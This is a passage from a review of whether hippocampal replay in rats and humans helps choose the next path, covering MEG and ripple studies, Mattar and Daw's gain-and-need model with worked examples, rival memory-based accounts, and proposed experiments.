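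MEG showed no sign of the upcoming pictures when people chose a move, but it did show sequences of pictures after the outcome. These sequences mostly replayed the move the person had just made, in forward order, with about 130 ms between pictures. They were strongest in flexible people after a surprising result. When strong forward replay followed a move, people were less likely to repeat that move from the same picture, and switching tended to earn them more points. In the terms used in rat research, this looks like background planning.

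Yet the flexible people did plan ahead. A separate classifier, trained to recognise the moves themselves, detected a person's second move before the result of the first had appeared, and more clearly in flexible people. Some trials hid the pictures after each move, and people still made a good second move 56% of the time, against 45% expected by chance. So either people can plan two moves ahead without replaying the pictures, or MEG missed the replay. It could have missed a mixture of forward and backward replay, because Eldar and colleagues' measure subtracts backward sequences from forward ones and the two could cancel out.

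During two-minute rests between blocks, less flexible people showed more replay, mainly of moves they had often made before. Eldar and colleagues suggest that this replay builds fixed habits. But differences in sequenceness between people may have little to do with replay. In Kern and colleagues' simulations, some people had higher sequenceness with no replay inserted than others had with 160 sequences a minute. Eldar and colleagues used an older version of the measure, which may be less prone to this problem.

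During one rest, just after people had learned new rewards for the pictures and before they had tried them out, they replayed the moves they would later choose. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* (2018) similarly found that signs of replay away from the task predicted how well people later revised their plans. In that study, people had minutes between learning about a change and acting on it. This would suit background planning better than Eldar and colleagues' task, which constantly switched between one move and two.

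The contrast with Wimmer and colleagues' result may arise because planning was useful at different times in the two studies. Their two worlds alternated at random, so preparing for the next choice straight after a reward was of little use. When preparation is useful, recordings from inside the brain also provide evidence of it. *Human hippocampal ripples prioritise model-based learning* (2025) reports that in 34 people with epilepsy, ripples after a reward carried information about which unvisited path would be most valuable to update.

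### Unfamiliar problems

Wimmer and colleagues' participants knew their paths almost perfectly, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people assemble a new one. Schwartenbeck, Baram and colleagues (2023), in *Generative replay underlies compositional inference in the hippocampal-prefrontal circuit*, asked 20 people to mentally break silhouettes down into blocks. Each silhouette contained three of four possible blocks, one of which was always present. At first, decoded sequences ran to that block from all the others, including the one that was missing. From about 1.6 seconds onward, they ran to it only from blocks that were in the silhouette. The brain seemed to be trying out arrangements and dropping the wrong ones.

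Veselic, Mohsen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with programs in replay*, tested whether such sequences are related to correct answers. Their 29 participants saw a cartoon face and a starting object, and had up to 20 seconds to work through three or four steps in their heads. One object might require them to change the face's hat, and another might send them to a different object depending on the hat. They had learned the individual steps but never practised these problems. The correct series of objects appeared in the MEG signal, with about 80 ms between objects, only on trials they later answered correctly. Less accurate participants also replayed wrong paths.

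This is a closer link between replay and success than most rat experiments have found, but the replay could be a result of finding the answer. The participants knew they might be asked about the path, so anyone who had already worked it out had a reason to rehearse it.

He and colleagues (2026) used implanted electrodes to record from the hippocampus and several cortical areas at once while 28 patients with epilepsy solved two puzzles of this kind, which resembled building with LEGO. Around hippocampal ripples, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, shifted toward a pattern representing the correct arrangement of the pieces. Replay of candidate arrangements was strongest during ripples, was closely coordinated with prefrontal activity, and predicted how efficiently the patients solved the puzzles.

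Of the human studies, this one is the most similar to the rat recordings. It links decoded sequences to ripples measured in the hippocampus, and the prefrontal changes resemble the coordination that Shin and colleagues found in rats. It supports a role for replay in working out an answer on the spot. But the sequences consist of decoded building blocks, not place cells firing in order, and the patients were working out how pieces fit together. People might use the same process to find a route to a reward, but the experiment did not test that.

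### Do the human results settle the dispute?

The human work makes it more plausible that a brain can use rapid sequences to consider options at the moment of choice, but it does not show that rats do this at a food well. Wimmer and colleagues' participants received detailed instructions and usually practised the structure of the task on an earlier day, whereas rats must learn the rules by trial and error, often over weeks of training.

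Novelty alone does not explain the difference between species. In *Human hippocampal theta–gamma coupling coordinates sequential planning during navigation* (2026), Huang, Bisby and colleagues asked 23 people to find their way around a grid of 16 pictures. Before they set off, theta power in the right hippocampus was higher when the goal was further away, but this was clear only for routes they had already travelled. The difference between old and new routes was not significant, and the study did not decode any sequences. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (2026) describes and models an MEG experiment in which people decided whether to accept an offer. They could calculate its value by stepping through a learned loop of nine objects. Activity moved through the loop as they deliberated, in the hippocampus on the first day and in the prefrontal cortex as well a week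 later. If training has a similar effect in rats, recordings from the hippocampus alone could miss some of the planning in an experienced animal.

It is also unclear whether the human signal comes from the hippocampus. Wimmer and colleagues found that activity rose there when sequences began, but the increase was centred on the visual cortex and extended into the hippocampus. They present this analysis as supplementary because signals from deep in the brain are hard to locate with MEG. They also found no general increase at 120–150 Hz, the band in which they looked for ripples. Even a sequence from the hippocampus need not be a plan. The memory model in *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* works without a goal, yet it reproduces an MEG result in which people replayed pictures in their true order after seeing them scrambled.

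None of these experiments altered replay to see whether choices changed, and only studies of patients with hippocampal damage can show whether people need the hippocampus to make such choices. A rat version of Wimmer and colleagues' task would be more informative than another human recording. Two start boxes could lead to the same two arms, with the amount of food in each arm drifting from trial to trial. If rats use replay to consider their options when they need to plan, they should replay both arms more often when the start box changes, and choose worse on trials when they don't replay both.

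## What could replay be for if it does not select the next path?

Replay that does not select the next path may still help the animal later. It might keep memories from fading, correct the animal's stored estimates of what its actions are worth, or train other parts of the brain. Replay might also result from how memories are linked, without the brain calculating what would be useful to the animal.

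### Keeping memories from fading

In animals and artificial neural networks, the same connections hold many memories, so learning something new can damage old ones. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting, and one remedy is to mix stored examples of old tasks into training on a new one. *The hippocampus as a generative model* suggests that replay could protect memories in the brain in a similar way.

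If replay maintains memories, it should favor important places that the animal has not visited lately, because ordinary experience refreshes its memory of the others. Gillespie and colleagues found roughly this pattern in rats, as did Wimmer and colleagues in people after feedback. The maintenance account predicts that replay of an important place will increase with the time since the last visit, even if the place has no bearing on the coming choice. It also predicts that an animal without replay will choose normally at first but later forget places, starting with those it has not visited lately.

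Van der Meer and Bendor propose in *Awake replay* that replay tags memories for the next sleep. If so, paths that a rat replays while awake should turn up more often in its sleep replay than other paths it has run just as often for the same reward. A correlation between awake and sleep replay would be weak evidence, since a rat might replay an important path more in both states. A stronger test would be to change what the rat replays while awake and check whether its sleep replay changes too.

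Neither proposal readily explains why replay so often runs backwards after a reward. Refreshing the memory of a path does not obviously require replaying it in reverse.

### Updating the value of each step

In 2018, Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed an explanation that also covers forward replay. They started from the reinforcement-learning idea that an animal stores a value for each action in each place, which is the total reward it expects to follow. When a rat first finds food at the end of a long path, only its last step led directly to food. The earlier steps are now worth more too, but their stored values have not changed yet.

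Replaying a step can correct its value with this rule:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ × max Q(s′, b)

Q(s, a) is the value of action a in place s, r is the immediate reward, and s′ is the place where the action leads. The rule multiplies the value of the best action b available in s′ by the discount γ, which makes distant rewards count for less. This calculation is called a backup.

A rat cannot replay everything at once, so it matters which step comes first. Mattar and Daw's answer is the step whose backup would most increase the reward the rat can expect from now on. A backup at place k can change only what the rat does at k, so any extra reward comes from its visits to k. The total benefit is the extra reward per visit, called gain, multiplied by the expected number of visits, called need:

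priority = gain × need

gain = Σ [π_new(b) − π_old(b)] × Q_new(k, b)

need = Σ γᵗ × P(the rat is at k after t steps)

The sum for gain runs over the actions b available at k, and π_old(b) and π_new(b) are the probabilities of choosing b there before and after the backup. The sum for need runs over all future steps and gives early visits more weight than late ones. A table of these expected visits from every possible starting place is called the successor representation.

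Suppose a track has five squares, numbered from left to right, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A rat starts each trial on square 1, and the trial ends when it reaches square 5. Stepping left from square 1 leaves it where it is. So far it has moved left and right at random. Today it finds food worth 1 on square 5 and learns that stepping right from square 4 is worth 1. Its values for all other steps are still zero. From now on it will take the better action wherever it knows of one, and choose at random otherwise.

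From the start of the next trial, its past wandering gives a need of 3.59 for square 1, 2.17 for square 2, 1.22 for square 3 and 0.55 for square 4. On need alone, the rat should replay square 1 first. But that backup would show only that square 1 leads to square 2, which still has a value of zero, so the gain is zero. Square 3 is the only place where a backup would change the rat's behaviour. Once the rat has replayed it, square 2 has something to gain, and then square 1:

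| Order of replay | New value of stepping right | Gain | Need | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square 3 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 | 0.45 | 1.22 | 0.55 |
| Square 2 | 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81 | 0.41 | 2.17 | 0.88 |
| Square 1 | 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73 | 0.36 | 3.59 | 1.31 |

Each gain is half the new value because the rat already stepped right half the time by chance. The replay runs backwards from the food, and the rat can learn the whole route from three backups.

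After many trials, the rat runs straight to the food. As it waits on square 1, the need is 1 for that square, then 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73 for squares 2, 3 and 4. The rat's values are already correct, so replaying any step would gain little. Mattar and Daw's simulations keep a tiny gain, g, for every step in case the world has changed. They also let a replay grow one step at a time. The longer replay updates every step in it, so the model adds up the gains and multiplies the total by the need of the newest square.

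Square 1 starts with the highest priority, g. Extending the replay to square 2 raises the priority to 2g × 0.9, or 1.8g, and extending it to squares 3 and 4 raises it to 2.4g and 2.9g. No new single-step replay has a higher priority than these extensions, so the sequence runs forward from the rat towards the food. In this example, the forward order depends on the leftover gain and the rule for extending a replay, whereas the reverse order follows almost directly from how value spreads.

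This is background planning even when the replay runs forward. The rat adjusts stored values and later takes the action with the highest value, rather than comparing complete routes and selecting one. A replay just before a run could change that run only if it changed which action had the highest value, so a rat with well-established values could replay the path to its goal many times with no effect on its choices.

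Gain also depends on whether the animal has an alternative, since learning that a path is bad is of little use if it is the only one available. In 2016, Ambrose and colleagues found that reverse replay on a straight track increased when they raised the reward at one end and decreased when they removed it, while forward replay hardly changed. Mattar and Daw's model reproduces this. It also produces replay into a shock zone, because an animal that can turn back benefits from knowing what lies ahead.

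*A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* raises several objections to the theory. To calculate gain, the brain would have to know how a replay would change behaviour before the replay happened. The theory predicts that replay will prioritise the present goal, contrary to what Gillespie and colleagues and Carey and colleagues found. It also predicts that reverse replay will decline more than forward replay as an animal learns, which does not match the data of Shin and colleagues or Igata and colleagues.

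The first objection is the least damaging, because the brain might use an approximation that takes less computation. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* considers prioritized sweeping, an approximation from artificial intelligence in which a surprising outcome triggers updates to the estimated values of the steps that could have led to it. However, this rule treats good and bad surprises alike, so it would not by itself explain Ambrose and colleagues' result.

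Stored values also have limits. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* argues that replay can do much of what planning does, but that people probably still need to calculate some values when they choose. Someone who is offered tea jelly for the first time has no experience of it to replay, and has to use what they know about tea and jelly to work out whether they would like it.

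Mattar and Daw broadened their view in a 2026 review. According to Omnicuris' summary, *The Neuroscience of Planning*, they now describe planning as a family of learning processes in which simulation often happens long before a decision. In their account, replay trains circuits elsewhere in the brain, and searching forward just before a choice is a special case.

### Deciding what is worth checking

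The 2018 theory assumes that the animal knows its environment. *Exploring replay* (Antonov and Dayan, 2025) shows how this assumption can go wrong. Its simulated agent lived in a maze where three corridors of different lengths led towards a reward, with barriers blocking all but the longest. After 2,000 moves, the researchers removed a barrier to open a shorter route. The agent kept to the long route for another 2,000 moves because its replay kept reinforcing what it already knew.

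They fixed this by including the agent's uncertainty in its description of each situation. An action can then be valuable for what it reveals. Suppose one lever pays off 51% of the time, and another has a payoff rate that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The unknown lever pays off 50% of the time on average, so it looks slightly worse. But if it pays off once, its expected rate rises to 67%, and if it fails, the agent can switch to the known lever. Over two pulls, with the second discounted by a factor of 0.9, trying the unknown lever first is worth about 1.03, compared with 0.97 for staying with the known one.

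In the maze, the new agent assigned some probability to a barrier having gone. Its replay began at the possible opening and ran backwards to the agent's location, which raised the value of going to check. If the agent found the barrier still there, updating one step at a time did not lower the values far enough back along the path, so the agent tended to move to nearby squares whose old values were still too high. It corrected those values properly only when it could evaluate and update a whole sequence together. Antonov and Dayan use the same model to explain the rest-period sequences in Ólafsdóttir and colleagues' experiment. On this account, the rats may have been working out whether it was worth testing the barrier between them and the rice.

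Value updating could therefore favour neglected places, since a rat that hasn't visited an arm for a long time is less sure what it holds. But replay of this kind should often lead to a visit. Gillespie and colleagues found no link between replay of the previous goal and a later visit to it, which fits maintenance better than exploration.

### Memories that cue one another

*A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* explains many of the same patterns with a model called CMR-replay, which does not store values or calculate benefits. The model comes from research on how people recall lists, where remembering one word tends to bring back the words next to it.

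The model keeps a running context, a blend of recent experiences in which older ones gradually fade. If a rat visits places A, B, C and D in turn, the context at C still contains traces of B and fainter traces of A. The model links C and this context in both directions, so either can bring back the other.

During rest, one place becomes active and brings back its context. That context activates another place, usually one the rat visited just before or just after. That place changes the context, which activates the next place, and so on. No place can appear twice in the same replay, so the activity moves along the path. At each step the replay has a 10% chance of ending, and it also ends if something unrelated to the task becomes active.

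Replay starts at a random place when the animal is asleep, and usually where the animal is resting when it is awake. Starting from that resting place is enough to produce the pattern Diba and Buzsáki observed, forward replay before a run and reverse replay after it, so the model can explain the pattern without using gain or need.

Two further assumptions explain much of the rest. The model forms links faster for novel or rewarding experiences, so food wells appear often in replay. It also makes a sequence less likely to start a replay the more the animal repeats it. Without this suppression, the strongest memories would be replayed most often, become even stronger and crowd out the others. The maintenance account also needs a mechanism like this, because the memories most in need of refreshing may be the hardest to reactivate.

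CMR-replay reproduces replay of distant places and of paths the animal never ran, as well as the effects of changing rewards, using the same parameters in every simulation. It is meant to match general patterns rather than exact numbers, and it assumes the suppression without modelling the cells that would cause it. Still, its results show that these patterns are poor evidence that replay calculates anything about future reward.

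Replay could still be useful for choice on this account. Mattar and Daw asked which replays would be most useful but left open how the brain might select them, so a simple memory mechanism could produce many of the useful ones. It would help to distinguish the theories if a rat found a large reward on a path and then learned that it could never take that path again. Mattar and Daw's rule would give the path no priority, because the rat would not expect to return and need would be zero. CMR-replay would still favour the reward because it was salient.

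### Teaching the rest of the brain

Replay may also create training material for other brain areas. *The hippocampus as a generative model* compares it to the Helmholtz machine, an early type of neural network that learns in two phases. In the "awake" phase, one part of the network infers the hidden causes of sensory input. In the "asleep" phase, another part starts from a cause and generates the sensory input that would go with it. The network then learns to infer the cause from this generated input, and each answer can be checked against the cause that produced it.

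On this view, the hippocampus sends replayed sequences to the cortex as practice examples. Plausible invented paths can serve as well as remembered ones, and replay should mainly improve new inferences. The review cites experiments in which people heard or saw cues during waking rest that they had earlier associated with certain memories. They later inferred the value of outcomes more accurately, but did no better when they could rely directly on past experience. This result is hard to explain if replay only maintains memories. However, under the generative view replay can also support consolidation, exploration and planning, so few patterns of replay could count against it.

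Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, propose more specifically that plans form in prefrontal cortex, in a network called the spacetime attractor. In earlier recordings from mice and monkeys that had memorised a sequence, different groups of prefrontal cells represented different steps at the same time. The proposed network could use such cells to work out a new route.

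In this network, one group of cells represents where the animal is now, another where it will be after one move, another after two, and so on. Cells in neighbouring groups excite each other if a single move connects their places. The animal's location enters the "now" group, and expected rewards enter the groups for later moves. Activity then settles into a pattern that satisfies

r(i, d) ∝ e^(βR(i, d)) × Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ r(j, d − 1) × Σₖ Aₖᵢ r(k, d + 1)

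Here r(i, d) is the activity of the cells that represent being at place i after d moves, and R(i, d) is the reward available there at that time. A is the map of the environment, equal to 1 where a move is possible and 0 otherwise, and β is the weight given to reward. A place stays active only if the animal could reach it from an active place one move earlier and go on to an active place one move later. The network thus finds a complete route without running through the alternatives one by one.

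Jensen and colleagues trained ordinary recurrent networks on a task in which the rewards at each place changed from move to move, and the networks developed much the same solution. The connections between successive steps had a correlation of 0.91 with the layout of the environment, compared with 0.72 for the layouts of other environments. Networks trained on simpler tasks did not reliably develop this solution. This makes the design plausible for a brain that has to plan in changing conditions, but the researchers say existing data cannot test it directly. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *A new theory of planning* (2025) describes plans to check whether cells that represent incompatible futures inhibit each other.

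Replay could help such a network learn. The network needs a copy of the map between every pair of successive steps, and learning each copy separately from real journeys would be slow. The hippocampus could train all the copies from the same experience by replaying stored journeys. In a familiar maze, the prefrontal cortex could then plan without replay, which might explain why replay in well-trained rats predicts their next choice so poorly. In a new maze, the animal might still have to search possible paths one at a time, perhaps using hippocampal sequences.

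The theory therefore predicts that interrupting replay will do the most harm while an animal is learning a layout and little harm once it knows the layout well, even if the goal keeps changing. But a trained rat might also plan very little, and Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that many laboratory tasks may rely on simpler mechanisms in other brain areas.

### Predictions that overlap

All of these accounts can explain why food wells appear so often in replay. They differ more in what should happen to neglected places and in what should change after a replay:

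| Account | What the animal should replay most | What should change afterwards | Main overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory maintenance | Important places it has not visited lately | Later memory for those places | Exploration also favours neglected places |
| Tagging for sleep | Experiences worth consolidating | What it replays in the next sleep | Context-driven retrieval also favours salient experiences, awake or asleep |
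| Value updating | Steps where a new value would improve choices it expects to face | Stored values, and the next choice if their ranking changes | Context-driven retrieval also produces reverse replay after a run and forward replay before one |
| Value updating with exploration | Routes to places where it is unsure what it will find | Visits to check those places | Maintenance also favours places it has not seen for a long time |
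| Context-driven retrieval | Salient experiences, and those linked to where it is resting | The strength of links between memories | Maintenance also predicts better memory later |
| Training other brain areas | Real or invented sequences that the cortex can learn from | Later inference and planning, even without replay at that time | Value updating also predicts better choices later |

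## Does replay reach reward sites because they are goals?

Replays often end at food wells, and this can be explained in two ways. On the goal reading, a replay ends at a well because the rat is now pursuing the food there. On the sampling reading, replay draws paths from the rat's world model regardless of what the rat wants at that moment, and some places come up more often because the rat found food there, went there often or met something striking there. The two readings usually predict the same replays, since rats tend to want to go where they have found food. Their predictions differ when what the rat wants changes but its history does not.

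### Three arms and no goal

Suppose a rat in a three-armed maze has found food eight times in the left arm, once in the middle and once in the right. Each replay runs to the end of an arm chosen at random, with probability proportional to how often the rat found food there. About 40 out of 50 replays will then end at the left well, although nothing in this process represents a goal.

These replays will also seem to predict the rat's choices. Suppose the rat enters the left arm on 80% of trials and each of the others on 10%, and that its choices and its replays have no influence on each other. They will still agree on 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66% of trials, twice what an experimenter would expect from guessing among three arms. (Pairing each choice with a replay from a different trial would expose this, because the agreement would stay at 66%.)

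Now the food moves to the right arm. After three rewards there, the rat goes right every time, but the totals are eight for the left arm, four for the right and one for the third, so 62% of replays still run to the left arm. The right arm needs seven rewards after the move to match the left arm's total. Sampling can therefore produce persistent replay of an old goal, which Gillespie and colleagues observed in rats.

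*A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* gives a more realistic version of this process. After each replayed step, the model rates every stored step as a candidate to come next:

priority = C × D × (1 − I)

C is the strength of the memory, which depends on reward and on how often the agent has taken the step. D is how close the candidate step is to the one just replayed, allowing for walls. I is a temporary inhibition that stops the replay from returning to steps it has just covered. The model has no term for the agent's current goal. Even so, when it favoured reverse sequences, simulated agents that learned from its replays performed nearly as well as agents using Mattar and Daw's rule on a track, in an open field and in a maze. They performed much worse when it did not favour reverse sequences.

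The rats in Pfeiffer and Foster's recordings had, according to Pfeiffer, trained for 20 to 30 days with a different home each day. If replay sampled places by past reward and every reward counted equally, the earlier homes would have dominated replay at the start of a session. But the new home appeared in ripples within the first four trials. To account for the preference for home, the sampling explanation has to give recent rewards more weight or treat each day separately, while the goal explanation needs neither assumption.

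### A larger reward at the end of the same run

In Ambrose and colleagues' 2016 experiment, the size of the reward affected reverse replay but hardly affected forward replay. The rats alternated between the two ends of the track whatever the rewards were, so they visited both equally often.

*Spatial localization of hippocampal replay requires dopamine signaling* reproduced the increase by quadrupling the liquid chocolate at one end of the track without any signal. On a familiar track, reverse replays at that end rose from 0.0033 to 0.0128 a second, or from about one every five minutes to one every 80 seconds. On a new track, they rose from 0.0019 to 0.0121 a second. Replays did not rise reliably at the other end, where the reward stayed the same.

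These replays are unlikely to encode goals. A reverse replay of the run just completed starts at the reward and leads away from it, and the rat's next destination is the other end of the track. But the result doesn't quite fit the three-arm example either. If a large reward attracted replays wherever the rat was, a rat at the small-reward end should have replayed the forward path to the large reward more often. The reward seems mainly to increase replay where the rat consumes it. Pfeiffer cites earlier work by Singer and Frank that also suggests this. They found that ripples were more frequent at rewarded sites and that cells were more likely to take part in them.

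The extra replay might also be a response to surprise, since a fourfold reward is larger than the rat expected as well as larger than before. *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals* suggests that replay may follow this difference between actual and expected reward, and notes that earlier tasks generally did not separate the two. Surprise does not easily explain Pfeiffer and Foster's result, however. Milk at the home well becomes less surprising with every trial, while a random well stays unpredictable, so if surprise drove replay, it should have favored the random wells.

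Reward also affects what rats replay in their sleep, when they are not travelling to a goal. In *Long‐Term Memory Updating Parallels Altered Awake and Sleep Hippocampal Replays*, the rewards at familiar places changed in size. Sleep replay favoured the places with larger rewards, a preference absent in the first rest session. Replay predicted the rats' choices on the day they began to update their memories, but not on a day without updating. This looks more like learning where the larger rewards are than pursuing them.

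Igata and colleagues (2021) made rats give up a familiar route and learn a new one for reward. The rats' replays traced the efficient route before the rats had adopted it. The replays also came to favour the newly important place, often in reverse order. That place was the current goal, a recent source of reward and a novelty all at once, so both readings predict that replay will favour it. The experiment does show that a replayed path can end at the rat's goal even when the rat is taking a different route.

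### Hungry one day, thirsty the next

Carey and colleagues (2019) changed which reward rats wanted without changing the maze. Four rats ran on a T-maze with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right, and could choose freely between them. The experimenters restricted the rats' food before one session and their water before the next. Hungry rats went to the food more often, and thirsty rats to the water. But hungry rats replayed the water arm more, and thirsty rats the food arm.

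Replay already showed this bias while the rats rested before the first run of the day. The four rats switched between hunger and thirst 15 times in total, and in 13 of those switches this early replay shifted in the opposite direction to behaviour. The bias continued between trials on the maze and during the rest afterwards.

This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that replay reaches reward sites because they are goals. Thirsty rats showed that they wanted water by going to it, but their replay favoured food. Sampling by past reward doesn't predict the result either, because the rats' replay changed overnight although their history of rewards on the maze had not.

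How recently the rats had visited each arm does not explain the bias in replay in any simple way. Before the first run, replay favoured the arm the rat had preferred the day before. After the last run, it favoured the arm the rat had just neglected. A preference for recent paths would explain only the first result, and a preference for neglected paths only the second. The model in *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* has the same difficulty. Its suppression of often-repeated paths fits the replay during rest after the task, but if that suppression lasted overnight, it would bias the next day's early replay towards what the rat now wanted, which is the opposite of what the recordings show.

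Replay might instead lag behind experience by a day. If so, more lopsided choices on one day should lead to more lopsided replay before the next session, but Carey and colleagues found no such relationship. Replay before a session did predict how lopsided the rat's choices would be later that day. Rats with a stronger preference for one outcome had replay that leaned further away from it, which suggests that hunger and thirst themselves affect replay. But there were only 15 pairs of consecutive sessions, so the study could have missed a modest effect of the previous day. Hunger and thirst also always alternated, so a rat that wanted the outcome in one arm had spent the previous day mostly in the other.

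Another reason for caution about paths that reach a reward is that the main analysis ignored the order of spikes. It treated each ripple as a single window and tested whether its spikes better fitted runs to the left or to the right. A separate search found 3,780 ordered sequences with the same overall bias toward the unwanted outcome, but more than half came from one rat. Among sequences beyond the fork, which distinguish the two destinations, the bias was not statistically significant (p = 0.29). There is therefore good evidence that replay does not favour the wanted outcome, but weaker evidence that whole paths favour the unwanted one. A faulty decoder is unlikely to explain the bias. It identified runs in the water arm more accurately than runs in the food arm (92% against 83%), but its accuracy did not differ between hungry and thirsty days.

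### Routes to goals that may come later

A rat that is thirsty today may be hungry tomorrow, so it could be useful to know the way to the food before then. Sagiv, Akam and colleagues (2024) develop this idea in *Prioritizing replay when future goals are unknown*. They theorise that replay builds a map of routes to candidate goals, before any reward is available or while the reward's location may still change. The map is a "geodesic" representation, organised around the shortest routes between places.

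The theory extends Mattar and Daw's. Their rule rates a replayed step by its gain and need, given the rewards the animal now expects. With several possible goals, the rating becomes an average, roughly

priority of a step = Σ P(g) × gain for g × need for g

where the sum runs over the candidate goals g, and P(g) is the probability that g will be the one that matters. If the rat is certain of its goal, only one term is left and the rule is the original one. On this view, the planning account and the map-building account describe the same process under different degrees of certainty about the goal.

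Old goals could persist in replay because a rat changes its choices faster than it revises its estimate of where goals tend to be. Suppose eight arms start with equal probabilities of 12.5%, and each reward moves the probability for that arm a tenth of the way towards 100% and reduces the others by a tenth (the rate is arbitrary). After 15 rewards in one arm, its probability is 82%. If the goal then moves, the old arm is still ahead by 48% to 42% after five rewards in the new arm, which overtakes it only at the sixth. The rat can switch arms after a single reward by returning to wherever it last found milk.

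So far this is hard to distinguish from the sampling reading with extra weight on recent rewards. But under the theory, a rat that knows the best route to a place from everywhere should gain nothing from replaying that route, however likely the place is to become a goal again. Gillespie and colleagues' rats knew their simple maze well and could have had little left to learn about the routes, which makes their replay harder for the theory to explain. The theory would fit only if the rats forgot routes or kept checking routes they already knew.

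The idea that replay prepares the rat for tomorrow also doesn't fully account for Carey and colleagues' result. It explains why a thirsty rat should replay the food arm at all, but not why the rat should favour that arm before its first run of the day, when water was the more urgent need.

An experiment could vary how often old goals return. One group of rats would learn that the goal often moves back to an earlier arm, and another group would learn that it never does, with the same number of visits and rewards in each arm. Sagiv and colleagues' theory predicts more replay of old goals in the first group, while sampling by past reward predicts no difference. Pfeiffer and Foster's task resembled the second condition, because no well served as home twice. The most common replay endpoint moved with the new home, as the theory would predict, though overnight forgetting could also explain this.

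### An experiment that would separate the readings

The decisive test is to change what a rat wants and see whether replay follows the new want before the first run. The rat must get no new experience of the place, and past rewards and visits must be equal. Several experiments come close. In Ólafsdóttir and colleagues' study, the rats had never entered or eaten in either arm of the T, yet their later sequences favoured the arm where they had seen rice. But the rice also made that arm more conspicuous, and the researchers did not change how much the rats wanted it. On the Honeycomb maze, the rats learned of the new goal through training that included unrewarded visits to the old one. Carey and colleagues cleanly changed what the rats wanted but let them choose their own runs, so visits were unequal, and the rats had always made the most recent ones when they had the opposite want.

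A better version would keep the hunger and thirst conditions but randomize their order. The maze would have a food arm, a water arm and an empty arm. On training days the experimenter would open one arm at a time, so that the rat visited all three equally often and collected food and water equally often, with neither the food arm nor the water arm always last. The rat would also need to eat and drink elsewhere in both states, to learn the value of food when hungry and water when thirsty.

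On a test day, the rat would arrive hungry or thirsty and wait in the centre with every arm closed while the experimenter recorded its ripples. The experimenter would then open all the arms and end the session after one choice, which would confirm what the rat wanted. The wells would be empty to keep the reward totals equal. More training days would restore the balance of visits before the next test.

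If replay endpoints are goals, a larger share of the replays during the wait should end at the water on thirsty days than on hungry days. If replay samples places according to past reward and visits, the share should be the same on both. If replay prepares the rat for unknown future goals, it should cover the food and water arms and largely ignore the third, with at most a modest bias towards what the rat currently wants. If thirsty rats again favoured the food arm, the unequal visits in the 2019 experiment could no longer account for it, and a theory of replay would have to explain why wanting something makes a rat replay the path to it less.

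This test has to measure where replays end, because the rat's choice could change without any replay. As *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains, an animal can pass simple tests of this kind by storing which places each action tends to lead to and combining that with what those places are now worth. A thirsty rat that knows a right turn leads to water can turn right as soon as water becomes more valuable, without imagining the path.

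A positive result would still be ambiguous, because a rat can want water without being about to go and get it. On some test days, the experimenter could block the water arm with a transparent barrier, having already taught the rat that the barrier stays in place all day. If a thirsty rat kept replaying paths to the water, its replay would depend on thirst, but if it switched to replaying paths to the arms it could still enter, its replay would depend on what it was about to pursue.

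## What happens when these sequences are disrupted or induced?

Changing what a rat wants can show whether its replay represents a goal, but not whether the rat uses the replay. To test that, experimenters have to change the hippocampal activity itself and see what the rat does.

### Cutting ripples short

Most of these experiments interrupt sharp-wave ripples, because a computer can detect a ripple far more easily than it can decode the path being replayed. Using electrodes in the hippocampus, the computer tracks the strength of the signal at ripple frequencies in real time. When the strength crosses a threshold, the computer sends a brief pulse of current to the ventral hippocampal commissure, a bundle of nerve fibres that connects the two hippocampi. The pulse suppresses firing for about a tenth of a second, which ends the ripple. Researchers call this closed-loop disruption, because brain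 activity triggers the stimulation.

Repeated pulses could harm a rat's performance for reasons unrelated to ripples. The usual control therefore delivers the same pulses roughly 150 to 250 ms after the computer detects a ripple, when the ripple has usually ended. Researchers also check that place fields stay the same, since a rat with a damaged map might do badly whatever happened to its replay. Ideally, they also include a task in which the same equipment does change behaviour, because a lack of effect might otherwise only mean that the method failed.

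Disrupting a ripple, even perfectly, removes everything in it, whether that is a path to the current goal, a path to an old goal or no path at all. Disruption can therefore show that a rat needs ripples for a task, but not that it needs to replay a particular path to choose where to go.

*Selective suppression of hippocampal ripples impairs spatial memory* (2009), an early disruption study, reported that rats did worse on a spatial memory task when ripples were eliminated after training. This supports a role for ripples in consolidation, but the study did not test their role in choices.

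In *Awake Hippocampal Sharp-Wave Ripples Support Spatial Memory*, Jadhav, Kemere and colleagues (2012) disrupted awake ripples while rats learned the W-shaped track alternation task that Singer and colleagues used. Only the outbound runs, from the centre to an outer arm, depended on remembering the last visit, because inbound runs always led back to the centre. Six rats received pulses that cut their ripples short over eight days of training, four received delayed pulses, and four had no implants.

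On outbound runs, all six rats with disrupted ripples learned more slowly than any of the eight controls, and they still performed worse than every control on the last two days. They did as well as the controls on inbound runs. Their place fields were as stable as those of the controls, and their cells reactivated normally during rest periods away from the track.

Awake ripples therefore matter for outbound runs, but the reason is less clear. A rat might need them to plan the next run, to remember the last one or to learn the rule over many trials. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that replay gives the prefrontal cortex information about past locations and future options. They switched three control rats to ripple disruption after the eighth day, and the rats' performance declined. If those rats already knew the rule, they must have needed ripples to apply it.

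### Longer ripples, and three tasks with no effect

In 2019, Fernández-Ruiz and colleagues used a virus to make rats' hippocampal cells sensitive to light, then shone light on the cells for 100 ms whenever a ripple began. This roughly doubled the ripple's length. On an M-shaped maze with the same alternation rule, the rats made more correct outbound choices in sessions with longer ripples than in sessions with no light. Inbound choices did not change. Light at a random delay after each ripple produced extra ripple-like bursts but no improvement, so extra activity alone was not enough.

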